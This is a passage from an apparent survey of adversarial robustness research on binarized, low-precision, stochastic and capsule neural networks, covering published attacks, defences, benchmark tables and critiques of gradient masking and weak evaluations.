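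IProp picks a few such units, at first 5% of the layer. A solver then searches for activations in the layer below that would produce the desired flips, breaking ties in favor of those closest to the current activations. IProp repeats this step down to the first hidden layer, where the solver searches for a change to the pixels within the budget. IProp then runs the changed image through the real network and keeps the change if the target's lead has grown. Each of these small problems takes a few seconds to solve, and no step uses a gradient.

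Khalil and colleagues tested IProp on 100 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, using networks with two to five hidden layers. Each attack had three minutes per image. The baseline was an iterated form of FGSM, which the conference abstract of *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* calls PGD. IProp changed more predictions than the baseline for nearly every network and perturbation budget, including budgets as small as 0.005. The baseline stopped improving after about 30 seconds, while IProp kept finding stronger perturbations. IProp did even better when it started from the result of running the baseline for five seconds.

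These results showed that gradient attacks were missing adversarial examples, but left open whether better gradient attacks could find them. Gupta and Ajanthan compared IProp with their rescaled PGD on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 units. Rescaled PGD changed more predictions at every budget they tried, and it scales to networks that IProp cannot handle. Search without gradients has remained useful for small problems. In *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), two general-purpose solvers found pixel flips that fooled networks trained on black-and-white MNIST digits.

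### Small and large data

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the widest comparison, *ARBiBench*. They trained a full-precision ResNet-18 and seven binarized versions of it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and attacked each with ten methods. They concluded that binarized networks are less robust than full-precision ones to white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 but more robust on ImageNet, and that on both datasets they are more robust to attacks that use only the model's outputs.

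Zhao and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images. The table multiplies this ratio by clean accuracy to recover accuracy under attack for the full-precision network, the original 2016 binarization method and ReActNet, a newer method that was the most accurate of the seven on ImageNet. N-Attack uses the output scores to estimate where adversarial examples are likely to lie around an image. The evolutionary attack uses only the final label. Budgets are 0.03, except for PGD on ImageNet, where they used 0.003.

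| Robust accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD | N-Attack | Evolutionary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full precision | 93.7 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-10, original binarized | 90.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 74.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ReActNet | 91.2 | 0.0 | 14.5 | 73.4 |
| ImageNet, full precision | 69.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 34.3 |
| ImageNet, original binarized | 54.4 | 14.3 | 1.1 | 45.6 |
| ImageNet, ReActNet | 60.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 49.0 |

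Attack strength explains the CIFAR-10 results. ReActNet kept 73.4% accuracy under the evolutionary attack and none under PGD at the same budget, so adversarial examples existed and the evolutionary attack missed them. Zhao and colleagues suggested that binarized networks base their decisions on smaller regions of the image, which an attacker with a limited number of queries is less likely to hit. Even so, that would make adversarial examples harder to find without reducing their number. The full-precision network's lead under PGD is also unconvincing, because an undefended ResNet-18 should have no accuracy left at this budget, and it had 0.00% in Gupta and Ajanthan's tests.

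Transfer attacks can mislead in the same way, because a low transfer rate from a very different network is weak evidence of robustness. Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial examples built on one binarized network usually fooled the others, while those built on the full-precision network did poorly against all seven. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a related design that uses lookup tables instead of weights. FGSM fooled an ordinary stand-in network on 89% of the images, but only 3.87% of those adversarial examples also fooled the target when it reduced each input value to one bit, and 23.61% did when it used six bits.

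On ImageNet, the original binarized network classified 14.3% of images correctly under PGD, against 1.7% for the full-precision network, although its clean accuracy was 15 points lower. Lower clean accuracy therefore does not explain its advantage. To look for a cause, Zhao and colleagues built a ten-class version of ImageNet and varied the training data and the size of the networks. With 6,000 images per class, the full-precision network was more robust, as on CIFAR-10. The binarized network was more robust with 1,200 images per class, or when both networks were cut to an eighth of their width. Changing the image resolution had no such effect. Binarization may thus improve robustness when a network has too little data or capacity to fit its task well.

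Large outputs are also unlikely to explain the whole advantage. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, another gradient attack, do not rely on softmax probabilities, and under both the original binarized network stayed far ahead on ImageNet. Under N-Attack and the Square attack, the full-precision network's accuracy fell to zero fastest as the budget grew. Some of the advantage is therefore probably real, but only for tiny perturbations. A budget of 0.003 is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so saving the attacked image as a normal file could erase the change. At the usual budget of 0.03, white-box attacks reduced every binarized network to zero accuracy.

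## Low-precision networks between 2 and 8 bits, 2018 to 2026

Most low-precision networks in real products use more than one bit per value. Phones, cameras and microcontrollers commonly run networks whose weights and activations are 8-bit integers, and researchers have trained networks with 2 to 5 bits. Reducing precision this way, called quantization, saves memory and energy. Many researchers also expected it to improve robustness, because rounding erases small differences and adversarial perturbations are small.

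### When rounding removes a perturbation

A common scheme rounds a value x between 0 and 1 to one of 2ᵏ evenly spaced levels, where k is the number of bits:

round((2ᵏ − 1)x) / (2ᵏ − 1)

With 3 bits there are eight levels, 0.143 apart. The value 0.30 rounds to 0.286. If an attacker raises it by 0.04, to 0.34, it still rounds to 0.286, so the change has no effect. If the value starts at 0.34, the same change takes it to 0.38, past the rounding boundary at 0.357. It then rounds to 0.429 instead of 0.286, so the change of 0.04 becomes a change of 0.143.

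If values are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, a change of 0.04 pushes about 28% of them across a boundary. Each of those moves by 0.143 after rounding, so the average change is still 0.04. Rounding concentrates the perturbation in fewer values without reducing the total, and an attacker can search for the perturbation that causes the most harmful crossings.

The effect of rounding pixels also depends on the number of bits. At 8 bits the levels are 1/255 apart, the same spacing as in an ordinary image file. An attack budget of 8/255 covers eight such steps, so rounding to 8 bits removes none of the perturbation.

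### Error amplification and defensive quantization

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, ran 128 CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions through a large residual network and compared the activations after the first convolutional layer. Rounding these activations to 3 bits brought the clean and attacked versions closer together at small perturbation budgets, but pushed them further apart above about 3/255.

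The benefit at small budgets probably depends on how many activations are close to zero. The network limits activations to the range from 0 to 6, so with eight evenly spaced levels, all values below 0.43 become zero and small changes to them disappear.

The perturbation is no longer small in deeper layers. If each layer makes it 1.5 times as large, it is about 58 times as large after ten layers. Lin and colleagues measured the gap between clean and attacked activations in VGG-16, another image network, and found that it widened from layer to layer, most severely with the fewest bits. They called this error amplification. The perturbation in the hidden layers is therefore usually too large for rounding to remove.

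Their remedy limits how much each layer can stretch a perturbation. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W preserves all lengths if WᵀW is the identity matrix I, so they added a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over the layers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If no layer increases the distance between any two of its inputs, neither does the whole network. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under FGSM at 8/255, with β = 0.001 for defensive quantization. The attack used the straight-through estimator for the rounding steps.

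| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Full precision | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 84.9 |
| Ordinary training, FGSM | 39.3 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| Defensive quantization, clean | 95.9 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Defensive quantization, FGSM | 49.1 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 50.4 |

Lin and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, quantized networks were less robust than the full-precision one at every bit width, and the gap grew as the number of bits decreased. In *ARBiBench*, Zhao and colleagues summarize this result as a weakness mainly of networks with more than 3 bits, which is the opposite of the trend in Lin and colleagues' table. Lin and colleagues did find a threshold, but it was in the size of the perturbation, not the number of bits.

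Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the penalty. It raised the full-precision network from 39.3% to 49.1%, and rounding added at most 2.7 points.

FGSM is also weak evidence for either conclusion. Under ten steps of PGD at the same budget, the ordinary full-precision network had 1% accuracy, and a network with defensive quantization and one-bit activations had 4%. Combined with PGD adversarial training, defensive quantization raised accuracy under this attack from 44% to 50%, but Lin and colleagues did not test this gain with stronger attacks. They also wrote that the method consistently improved robustness to transfer attacks. Without adversarial training, however, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under transferred PGD at 8/255 fell from 64% to 50%.

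Lin and colleagues also retested a 2018 defence by Rakin and colleagues, which quantizes activations after passing them through tanh, a function that is flat at both ends. With 2-bit activations and adversarial training, the network kept 71.03% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 61.57% under a transfer attack, a clear sign of gradient masking. The full-precision network kept 50.51% and 65.58% under the same attacks. Replacing tanh with a clipped ReLU removed both the masking and the apparent advantage, and the 2-bit network then kept 48.90% and 59.44%.

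### Transfer between bit widths

Even if quantization does not remove adversarial examples, it might stop an attacker from reusing them between versions of a network. Manufacturers often ship a compressed version of a public full-precision network, so an attacker may have only one of the two. Using small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, tested attacks on the compressed network itself and attacks transferred in each direction between it and the full-precision network.

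Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues found that quantization above 8 bits hardly affected any of the attacks they tested. At 4 bits there was some protection, which they attributed mostly to clipping. Their 4-bit format had only one bit for the whole-number part, so it cut off large weights and activations. For example, if an adversarial example fools the full-precision network by driving one activation from 0.5 to 5, a quantized network that caps that activation at 1 removes most of the change. They called the protection marginal, and warned that an attack on a widely sold compressed product could also work on the original network and its other compressed versions.

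A year later, Bernhard and colleagues reported that adversarial examples transferred very poorly between networks of different bit widths, and gave two reasons. Quantization shift occurs when rounding maps a clean and an altered value to the same level, so the perturbation has no effect. Gradient misalignment occurs when the approximate gradient of a quantized network points in a different direction from the full-precision network's gradient. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) found both effects in 16-bit and 8-bit networks, but concluded that how well attacks transferred depended heavily on the combination of attack and model.

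Part of the disagreement is about attack strength. Bernhard and colleagues set the Carlini-Wagner attack to stop just past the decision boundary, which makes it a weak transfer attack. In *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023), Yang, Lin and colleagues used an iterative attack with momentum and a large budget of 16/255 on ImageNet. Examples built on a full-precision ResNet-18 fooled its 8-bit version 99.0% of the time, its 4-bit version 88.4% and its 2-bit version 85.4%. The difference in precision therefore protected about one image in seven at 2 bits and almost none at 8, and only against an attacker who did not have the quantized network.

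Quantization can also help an attacker. Yang and colleagues tested attacks made with a substitute network whose architecture differed from the target's. In ten of the twelve pairings, attacks made with a 2-bit substitute succeeded more often than those made with a full-precision one. For example, a 2-bit ResNet-34 substitute fooled a 2-bit ResNet-18 95.3% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a full-precision ResNet-34. Fine-tuning a substitute for one epoch to work at several bit widths at once raised the success rate against quantized targets by 2.6 to 31.1 percentage points over the best earlier attack.

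### EMPIR

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) combined networks of different precision in an ensemble called *EMPIR*. They believed that low-precision networks were more robust but less accurate on clean images, and hoped that the ensemble would be both robust and accurate. Their CIFAR-10 version had one full-precision network, one with 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one with 2 bits for both, and it chose a class by majority vote. The two low-precision networks added less than 25% to the computation and memory of the full-precision network.

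Averaged over four attacks, robust accuracy rose from 4.9% to 47.5% on MNIST, from 11.6% to 26.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 10.3% to 20.9% on ImageNet. Much of the gain came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, under which the CIFAR-10 ensemble had 48.5% accuracy and the single network had 13.4%. Sen and colleagues ran this attack for only 50 iterations. The attack has no fixed budget, so high accuracy against it is again a reason to suspect that the attack was too weak. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, about three times the usual budget, the ensemble had 13.6% accuracy and the single network had 10.7%.

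Sen and colleagues averaged the attack gradient over only the networks that voted for the winning class. If two of the three networks voted for it, the attack ignored the third at that step.

Tramèr and colleagues averaged the class probabilities of all three networks and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss of the average. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, a third of the original budget.

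This attack targeted the average of the three networks' probabilities, which can disagree with their majority vote. For example, if two networks give the correct class a probability of 0.6 and a wrong class 0.4, while the third gives them 0 and 1, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6. The average is then wrong, but the majority vote is still right. Tramèr and colleagues had planned to try a better loss if this one failed, but did not need it. Using networks of different precision did not protect the ensemble against an attack on all of them together.

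### 8-bit networks on real devices

Earlier evidence on other bit widths was inconsistent. *ARBiBench* cites a 2023 benchmark in which robustness generally fell as the number of bits rose from 2 to 8, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found. A 2023 review, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, also noted contradictory experimental results. Weak attacks and masked gradients could produce such contradictions, and Gupta and Ajanthan had shown that masking could be severe in one-bit networks.

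*Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) studied a small CIFAR-10 network of a kind that runs on microcontrollers. Costa and Pinto had attacked 8-bit and full-precision versions of this network with query attacks and found the 8-bit version far more robust to some of them. Huckelberry and colleagues instead sent 50,000 images to the 8-bit network, recorded only its predicted labels, and trained a much larger substitute network on the images and labels. The substitute agreed with the target on 82 to 84% of images. They then generated PGD adversarial examples on the substitute, with perturbations of up to 8/255, and tested them on the target. They repeated the procedure for the full-precision version.

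| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | ZOO | Square attack | Boundary attack | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 24.7 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 40.2 |
| 8 bits | 87.5 | 82.3 | 6.5 | 38.0 |

The first three columns show Costa and Pinto's results. The boundary attack uses only the network's predicted labels. It starts from a badly distorted image and moves toward the original while the label stays wrong. It fooled both networks, though with much larger changes on the 8-bit one (0.08, compared with 0.01 for the other).

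Transferred PGD damaged the two networks about equally, so the large gaps under ZOO and the Square attack are poor evidence of robustness. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute those gaps to gradient masking, but masking does not affect the Square attack. A likelier cause is that the 8-bit network also rounds its output scores. If a change to the input lowers the correct class's probability from 99.99% to 99.9%, rounding can hide the difference, so the attack's search makes no progress.

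Huckelberry and colleagues also conclude that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. Their figures do not support this, because the full-precision network was almost as vulnerable. The 38% estimate of the 8-bit network's robustness is also probably too high, since the Square attack shows that 40.2% is far too high for the full-precision version.

A white-box test avoids the problem of rounded scores. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) ran one on networks that use brain signals (EEG) to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. They simulated 8-bit arithmetic in a way that let gradients through, and attacked with 20-step PGD from five random starts. At ε = 0.005 on the standardized signal, one network design had 22.8% accuracy under attack at full precision and 22.6% at 8 bits, and the other had 42.4% and 42.1%. Clean accuracy was about 57 to 58%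 in all four cases.

Rehman and Shafique also found that adversarial examples built on either the original or the 8-bit network worked almost as well on the other. The two networks' gradients had a cosine similarity of at least 0.996, so PGD got nearly the same information from both. On a small Nvidia computer running mostly 8-bit arithmetic, the deployed networks gave the same predictions as the simulated ones on 95 to 98% of inputs, clean and attacked. The evidence covers one dataset and only gradient attacks, but it is the most direct comparison at 8 bits and indicates that any robustness benefit is very small.

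### Lower bit widths, vision transformers and language models

Recent work at 4 and 2 bits has concentrated on adversarial patches, which change a small area of the image by any amount instead of changing every pixel slightly. Rounding is a poor defence against large changes. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) transferred patches built on a full-precision ResNet-20 to other architectures at 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits. Attack success rates stayed above 70% even at 2 bits.

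The same study reports an apparent benefit from 8-bit conversion for Swin-S, a vision transformer, which divides an image into tiles and processes them with attention. Two patch attacks succeeded 91.8% and 85.3% of the time at full precision, and 62.1% and 59.8% after conversion. These drops of 25 to 30 points are much larger than the differences in the EEG networks. They could reflect real robustness, but the patches may only need further optimization against the converted network. A convincing test would include that optimization, and would also run PGD and the Square attack with small changes allowed to every pixel.

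*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) tested 12 code-writing language models before and after quantization by changing characters, words and sentences in their instructions. The quantized models were more robust in many cases, but on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the original Llama models did better in 15 of 18 comparisons. Such generic rewording is closer to a reliability test than to an adaptive attack.

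## Stochastic activations, 2018 to 2026

Binarized and low-precision networks usually give the same output every time they process the same image, so an attacker can study a fixed output. Other designs change the network at random between predictions, so the attacker gets stochastic gradients.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed a method (SAP) that works on a network after training. Each layer computes its activations as usual, then draws some at random to keep and sets the rest to zero. Larger activations are more likely to survive. In each draw, activation hⱼ has the probability

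pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

The layer makes r draws with replacement, so activation j survives with probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. SAP divides every survivor by its qⱼ, which keeps the average value the same. Suppose a layer has the activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 and makes four draws. The largest survives 87% of the time and becomes 4.6. The smallest survives 34% of the time and becomes 2.9.

Dhillon and colleagues justified the randomness with game theory, treating the attacker and the network as opponents in a zero-sum game, where the best strategy is in general a random mixture. If perturbation A fools only network 1 and perturbation B fools only network 2, an attacker who knows which network is in use always succeeds, but one who faces a coin flip between them succeeds only half the time. The argument is sound, but the benefit disappears if a third perturbation fools both networks.

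Tests of stochastic activation pruning (SAP) on a CIFAR-10 network used two attacks. One was an iterative attack that averaged ten gradients at each step. The other built adversarial examples on the ordinary network and transferred them to the SAP network.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, direct attack | 89.8 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 31.0 |
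| SAP, direct attack | 83.3 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| SAP, transfer from the ordinary network | 83.3 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 50.8 |

The transfer attack did much more damage than the direct one, which is a sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues noticed this and explained that iterative attacks on SAP are noisier and need more computation. They also tried dropout, which removes activations regardless of size, and Gaussian noise on the weights or activations. None of these helped, and they left open why SAP was different.

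### What averaging does

Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduces the noise in the gradient by averaging it over random draws. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across draws. PGD uses only the sign, and a single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. The average of n draws has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so its sign is right 62% of the time with ten draws and 84% with 100.

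If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image behave like this, a step based on one draw moves about 245 more values in the right direction than in the wrong one. Averaging 100 draws raises the difference to about 2,100. In a nearly linear network, the damage from a step is proportional to this difference, so averaging makes the step more than eight times as effective.

Each step then takes 100 times as much computation. Athalye and colleagues argued that this should not count in the defender's favour, since making adversarial examples slower to compute does not make a network more robust.

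### The 2018 study

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table gives the accuracy of each defence without any adversarial training that its designers had added.

| Defence | Type of masking | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack (%) |
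|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixels | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0 |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 5 |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding images | Shattered | ImageNet, 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0 |
| SAP | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 0 |
| PixelDefend (cleans images with a generative model) | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 9 |
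| Defense-GAN (same idea, different model) | Vanishing | MNIST, 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55 |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 15 |

The ℓ2 budgets in the table are per-pixel averages. Both defences without masking used adversarial training, and their designers' claims held up. The claim for the cascade version was modest, though, since ordinary adversarial training kept over 70% accuracy at the same budget of 0.015.

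The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible". Uesato and colleagues broke the defence, as did Athalye and colleagues, who used EOT. The EOT attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack on an image counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

Thermometer encoding applied the linearity hypothesis to the input. It replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, in which digit k is 1 if the value exceeds k/l, where l is the number of levels. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to stop the network from responding linearly to small changes, and its designers reported 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031, or 80% with adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial examples made on another adversarially trained network lowered the 80% to 67%, and were more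 effective than the special attack the designers had built for the discrete inputs.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, replacing each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1% at half the budget and 0% at the full budget. With adversarial training, it fell to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. The attack used in training had probably been too weak, as with k-winners-take-all.

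### The erratum on SAP

For SAP, Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reported 9% accuracy at ε = 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) explained that this result depended on a mistake in Carlini's re-implementation, which left out SAP's step of averaging the output over several passes before choosing a class. Without that step, the re-implementation needed twice the prescribed number of draws per layer to keep clean accuracy near 83%, and the extra draws made the network less random.

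Against the correct version, the averaging attack produced the chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the images, even after more than 10,000 steps at ε = 0.031. Adversarial examples transferred from the undefended network succeeded on 70%. Dhillon and Carlini therefore used SAP, with its random pruning, for the forward pass but computed the gradient through the undefended network. This use of BPDA reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

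Averaging may have failed partly because it gives a biased gradient here. EOT assumes that the random draws do not depend on the image, but in SAP a larger activation is more likely to survive. In the example above, the average output of the smallest activation rises one for one with the activation, so the correct gradient is 1. But if the attack holds the survivors fixed and differentiates through the division by qⱼ, its gradients average only about 0.24, however many draws it uses. The undefended network gives the correct gradient because it passes the activation on unchanged. Gaussian noise of constant size does not cause this bias, which may be why it gave Dhillon and colleagues no apparent robustness.

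### Noise learned during adversarial training

Later designs combined noise with adversarial training, so the relevant question became whether noise adds anything to adversarial training alone. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, replaced each weight or activation v with

v + αη

where η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's values, and each layer learns its own α. Under ordinary training, α shrank below 0.01 in every layer, because noise makes the training data harder to fit. Adversarial training kept it larger in some layers, mostly early ones. On CIFAR-10, the noisy network had 45.94% accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255, which Rakin and colleagues gave as 6.8 points more than adversarial training alone.

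The retest by Popovic and colleagues covered five variants of the method at two budgets. Under PGD with 25 noise draws per step, all ten noisy networks were less robust than the plain one, by 2.7 to 8.3 points. Six noisy versions of a vision transformer lost 1.1 to 1.7 points of robustness with only five draws, so more draws might widen the gap. Clean accuracy rose in all 16 cases. Weaker adversarial training usually raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness, so the noise probably weakened the training attack too.

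*Learn2Perturb* (2020) used a stronger test, with 80 random draws per PGD step on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack was 48.65% for parametric noise injection, 51.19% for Adv-BNN, which uses random weights, and 53.34% for the paper's own learned noise. These results compare the noisy designs only with each other. To show that the noise itself helps, each design would have to beat the same network given the same adversarial training without noise, which parametric noise injection failed to do.

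Adv-BNN is a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of likely values for each weight and draws new weights for each prediction. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), Bender, Li and colleagues agreed with earlier work that this randomness alone does not make a network robust. They added a penalty that spreads the network's sensitivity evenly over the pixels, and reported better results than Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 without generating adversarial examples during training.

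Robust accuracy can depend heavily on the number of draws. *DRIFT* (2025), a study of another random defence, ran PGD with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered robust accuracy by 5.8 points at ε = 1/255 and by about 19 points at ε = 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws lowered it by 6.3 points, so accuracy was still falling and 20 draws were probably too few.

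*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that EOT, which averages gradients over the noise, was no stronger than ordinary PGD against its design. This can happen if the noise is small compared with the gradient. Noise that small hides little of the gradient from the attacker, so most of the robustness probably comes from the training.

### Units that compete at random

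The largest claim in this family is for stochastic local winner-take-all networks, which Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues presented as highly robust in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021). Each layer divides its units into small blocks. In each block, one unit passes on its value and the others output zero. The winner is chosen at random, with larger values more likely to win, whereas k-winners-take-all networks choose winners deterministically. If a block has two units with the values 2 and 1, the softmax function gives a 73% chance of the output (2, 0) and a 27% chance of (0, 1).

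Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, added PGD adversarial training and tested the networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The largest network had 92.26% accuracy on clean images and 84.3% under 20-step PGD, compared with 85.41% and 55.78% for the same architecture with ReLU units and the same kind of training. Under AutoAttack, the stochastic network kept 82.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than the best other method they listed, which used extra training data.

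Panousis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack's gradient attacks while averaging over 20 draws per step. One of these attacks alone reduced the largest network's accuracy to 79.00%, compared with 82.60% under all four AutoAttack attacks without averaging. They called the loss negligible. It is small, but it shows that 82.60% was too high, and evaluators should keep adding draws until accuracy stops falling.

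Another reason for doubt is that the Square attack in AutoAttack is weak against random networks. A unit's chance of winning also depends on the image, as its chance of survival does in SAP, where averaging failed and a different backward pass succeeded. A similar attack could pick winners at random on the forward pass and, on the backward pass, let every unit contribute in proportion to its chance of winning. An attacker could also transfer adversarial examples from a network in which the largest unit always wins. No independent group seems to have tried either attack, so a gain of nearly 30 points over the same training with ReLU units is hard to accept.

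### Attackers who can retry

Robust accuracy can mislead for a random network even when it is measured correctly, because it gives the chance of surviving a single attempt. If the network classifies an altered image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.99, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) named this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker only needs to resubmit the same image and see the label.

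Fixing the random numbers in advance removes this weakness. The network's average accuracy on the first attempt stays the same, and repeating the attempt gains nothing. Lucas and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one, even with the 100 copies that the method's inventors used.

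Lucas and colleagues used PGD to test whether an attacker who knows the fixed noise can exploit it. The fixed and random versions of smoothing were equally robust once the vote included about five copies. The fixed and random versions of a defence that adds noise and then refines the image were also nearly identical. The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy was 88% with random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. Alternating between three patterns matched the random version. An attacker could easily average over three patterns, so much of the gap may come from the attack's failure to account for changing noise, not from a benefit of unpredictability.

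A random network's robustness has to be measured over its whole distribution of outputs. Suppose an altered image fools the network 60% of the time, so that its average accuracy on that image is 40%. If an attack counts as successful only when the image fools the network in all ten of ten attempts, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. If one error in ten attempts is enough, it succeeds 99.99% of the time. Evaluators need to choose the criterion that matches the number of attempts an attacker would get. A spammer can send a message many times, while someone who holds up an altered badge to a camera may get one chance. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence also test a version with fixed randomness.

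### Noise against query attacks

Randomness is more useful against attackers who see only the network's outputs, because noise can hide the small differences in score that a query attack follows. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) found that adding a little noise to the input neutralized most of the eight query attacks tested while almost preserving accuracy. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the protection depends on the ratio between the defender's noise and the changes the attacker makes to probe the network. Larger probes help the attacker but give less information about the network's behaviour near the image. The defender can add more noise but loses some accuracy, and Qin and colleagues reduced this loss by fine-tuning the network on noisy images.

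The newest measurements come from Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, the Square attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on every image at ε = 0.05, using 115 queries on average. Input noise of scale 0.01 reduced the success rate to 89.8% and raised the average for successful attacks to 310 queries. Doubling the noise reduced the success rate to 79.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points. The success rate was 66.2% with noise on the final scores and 70.9% with noise on the internal features. At ε = 0.1, all of these success rates were above 96%.

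The attacker can compensate by sending each image several times and averaging the scores. The next table shows the success rate of the Square attack with this averaging. Random scaling, Dashtbani and colleagues' own defence, multiplies all the final scores by a random factor, here between 0.5 and 10 or between 0.5 and 1,000, so the predicted label never changes.

| Attack success rate (%) by queries per step | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
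|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, scale 0.01 | 56.8 | 82.7 | 97.0 | 92.8 | 83.7 |
| Noise on the final scores | 56.5 | 69.9 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 84.4 |
| Noise on internal features | 58.9 | 71.6 | 84.9 | 86.6 | 83.9 |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5 | 55.5 | 62.5 | 72.2 | 74.1 |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3 | 42.5 | 75.7 | 70.1 | 73.2 |

The first two columns come from 2,000 images and at most 1,000 steps, and the others from 1,000 images. The rates for added noise fall again at 100 queries per step, probably because a limit of 10,000 queries then allows only 100 steps. With 25 queries per step, input noise stopped the attack on only 3% of the images, but successful attacks needed about 1,260 queries on average, about eleven times as many as without the noise.

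Random scaling looks stronger, but averaging is a poor way to attack it. The factor cancels if the attacker uses the scale-free loss from AutoAttack. For scores of 8, 5 and 2, the top class's lead divided by the gap between first and third is 3/6 = 0.5. Multiplying the scores by 7 gives 21/42, which is also 0.5. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scaled scores, so a single query per image would remove the randomness. If the service returns only probabilities, large factors round most of them to 0 or 1 and the ratio is lost. The attacker could then use a label-only attack, which random scaling does not stop. According to Dashtbani and colleagues, such attacks need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the best score-based attacks.

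## Capsule networks, 2018 to 2023

In ordinary networks, and in nearly all the designs covered so far, an activation is a single number. Capsule networks use vectors, and they recompute the strength of some of their connections for every image. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, introduced the version that most later robustness studies attacked. They wanted a network that recognizes objects from the arrangement of their parts. Claims about adversarial examples first appeared the following year.

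### Votes and routing

A capsule is a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length, which is always below 1, represents the probability that a particular object, such as a digit, is present in the image. Its direction represents properties such as width, slant and stroke thickness. The original MNIST network has 1,152 lower capsules of eight numbers each and ten output capsules, one for each digit, of 16 numbers each.

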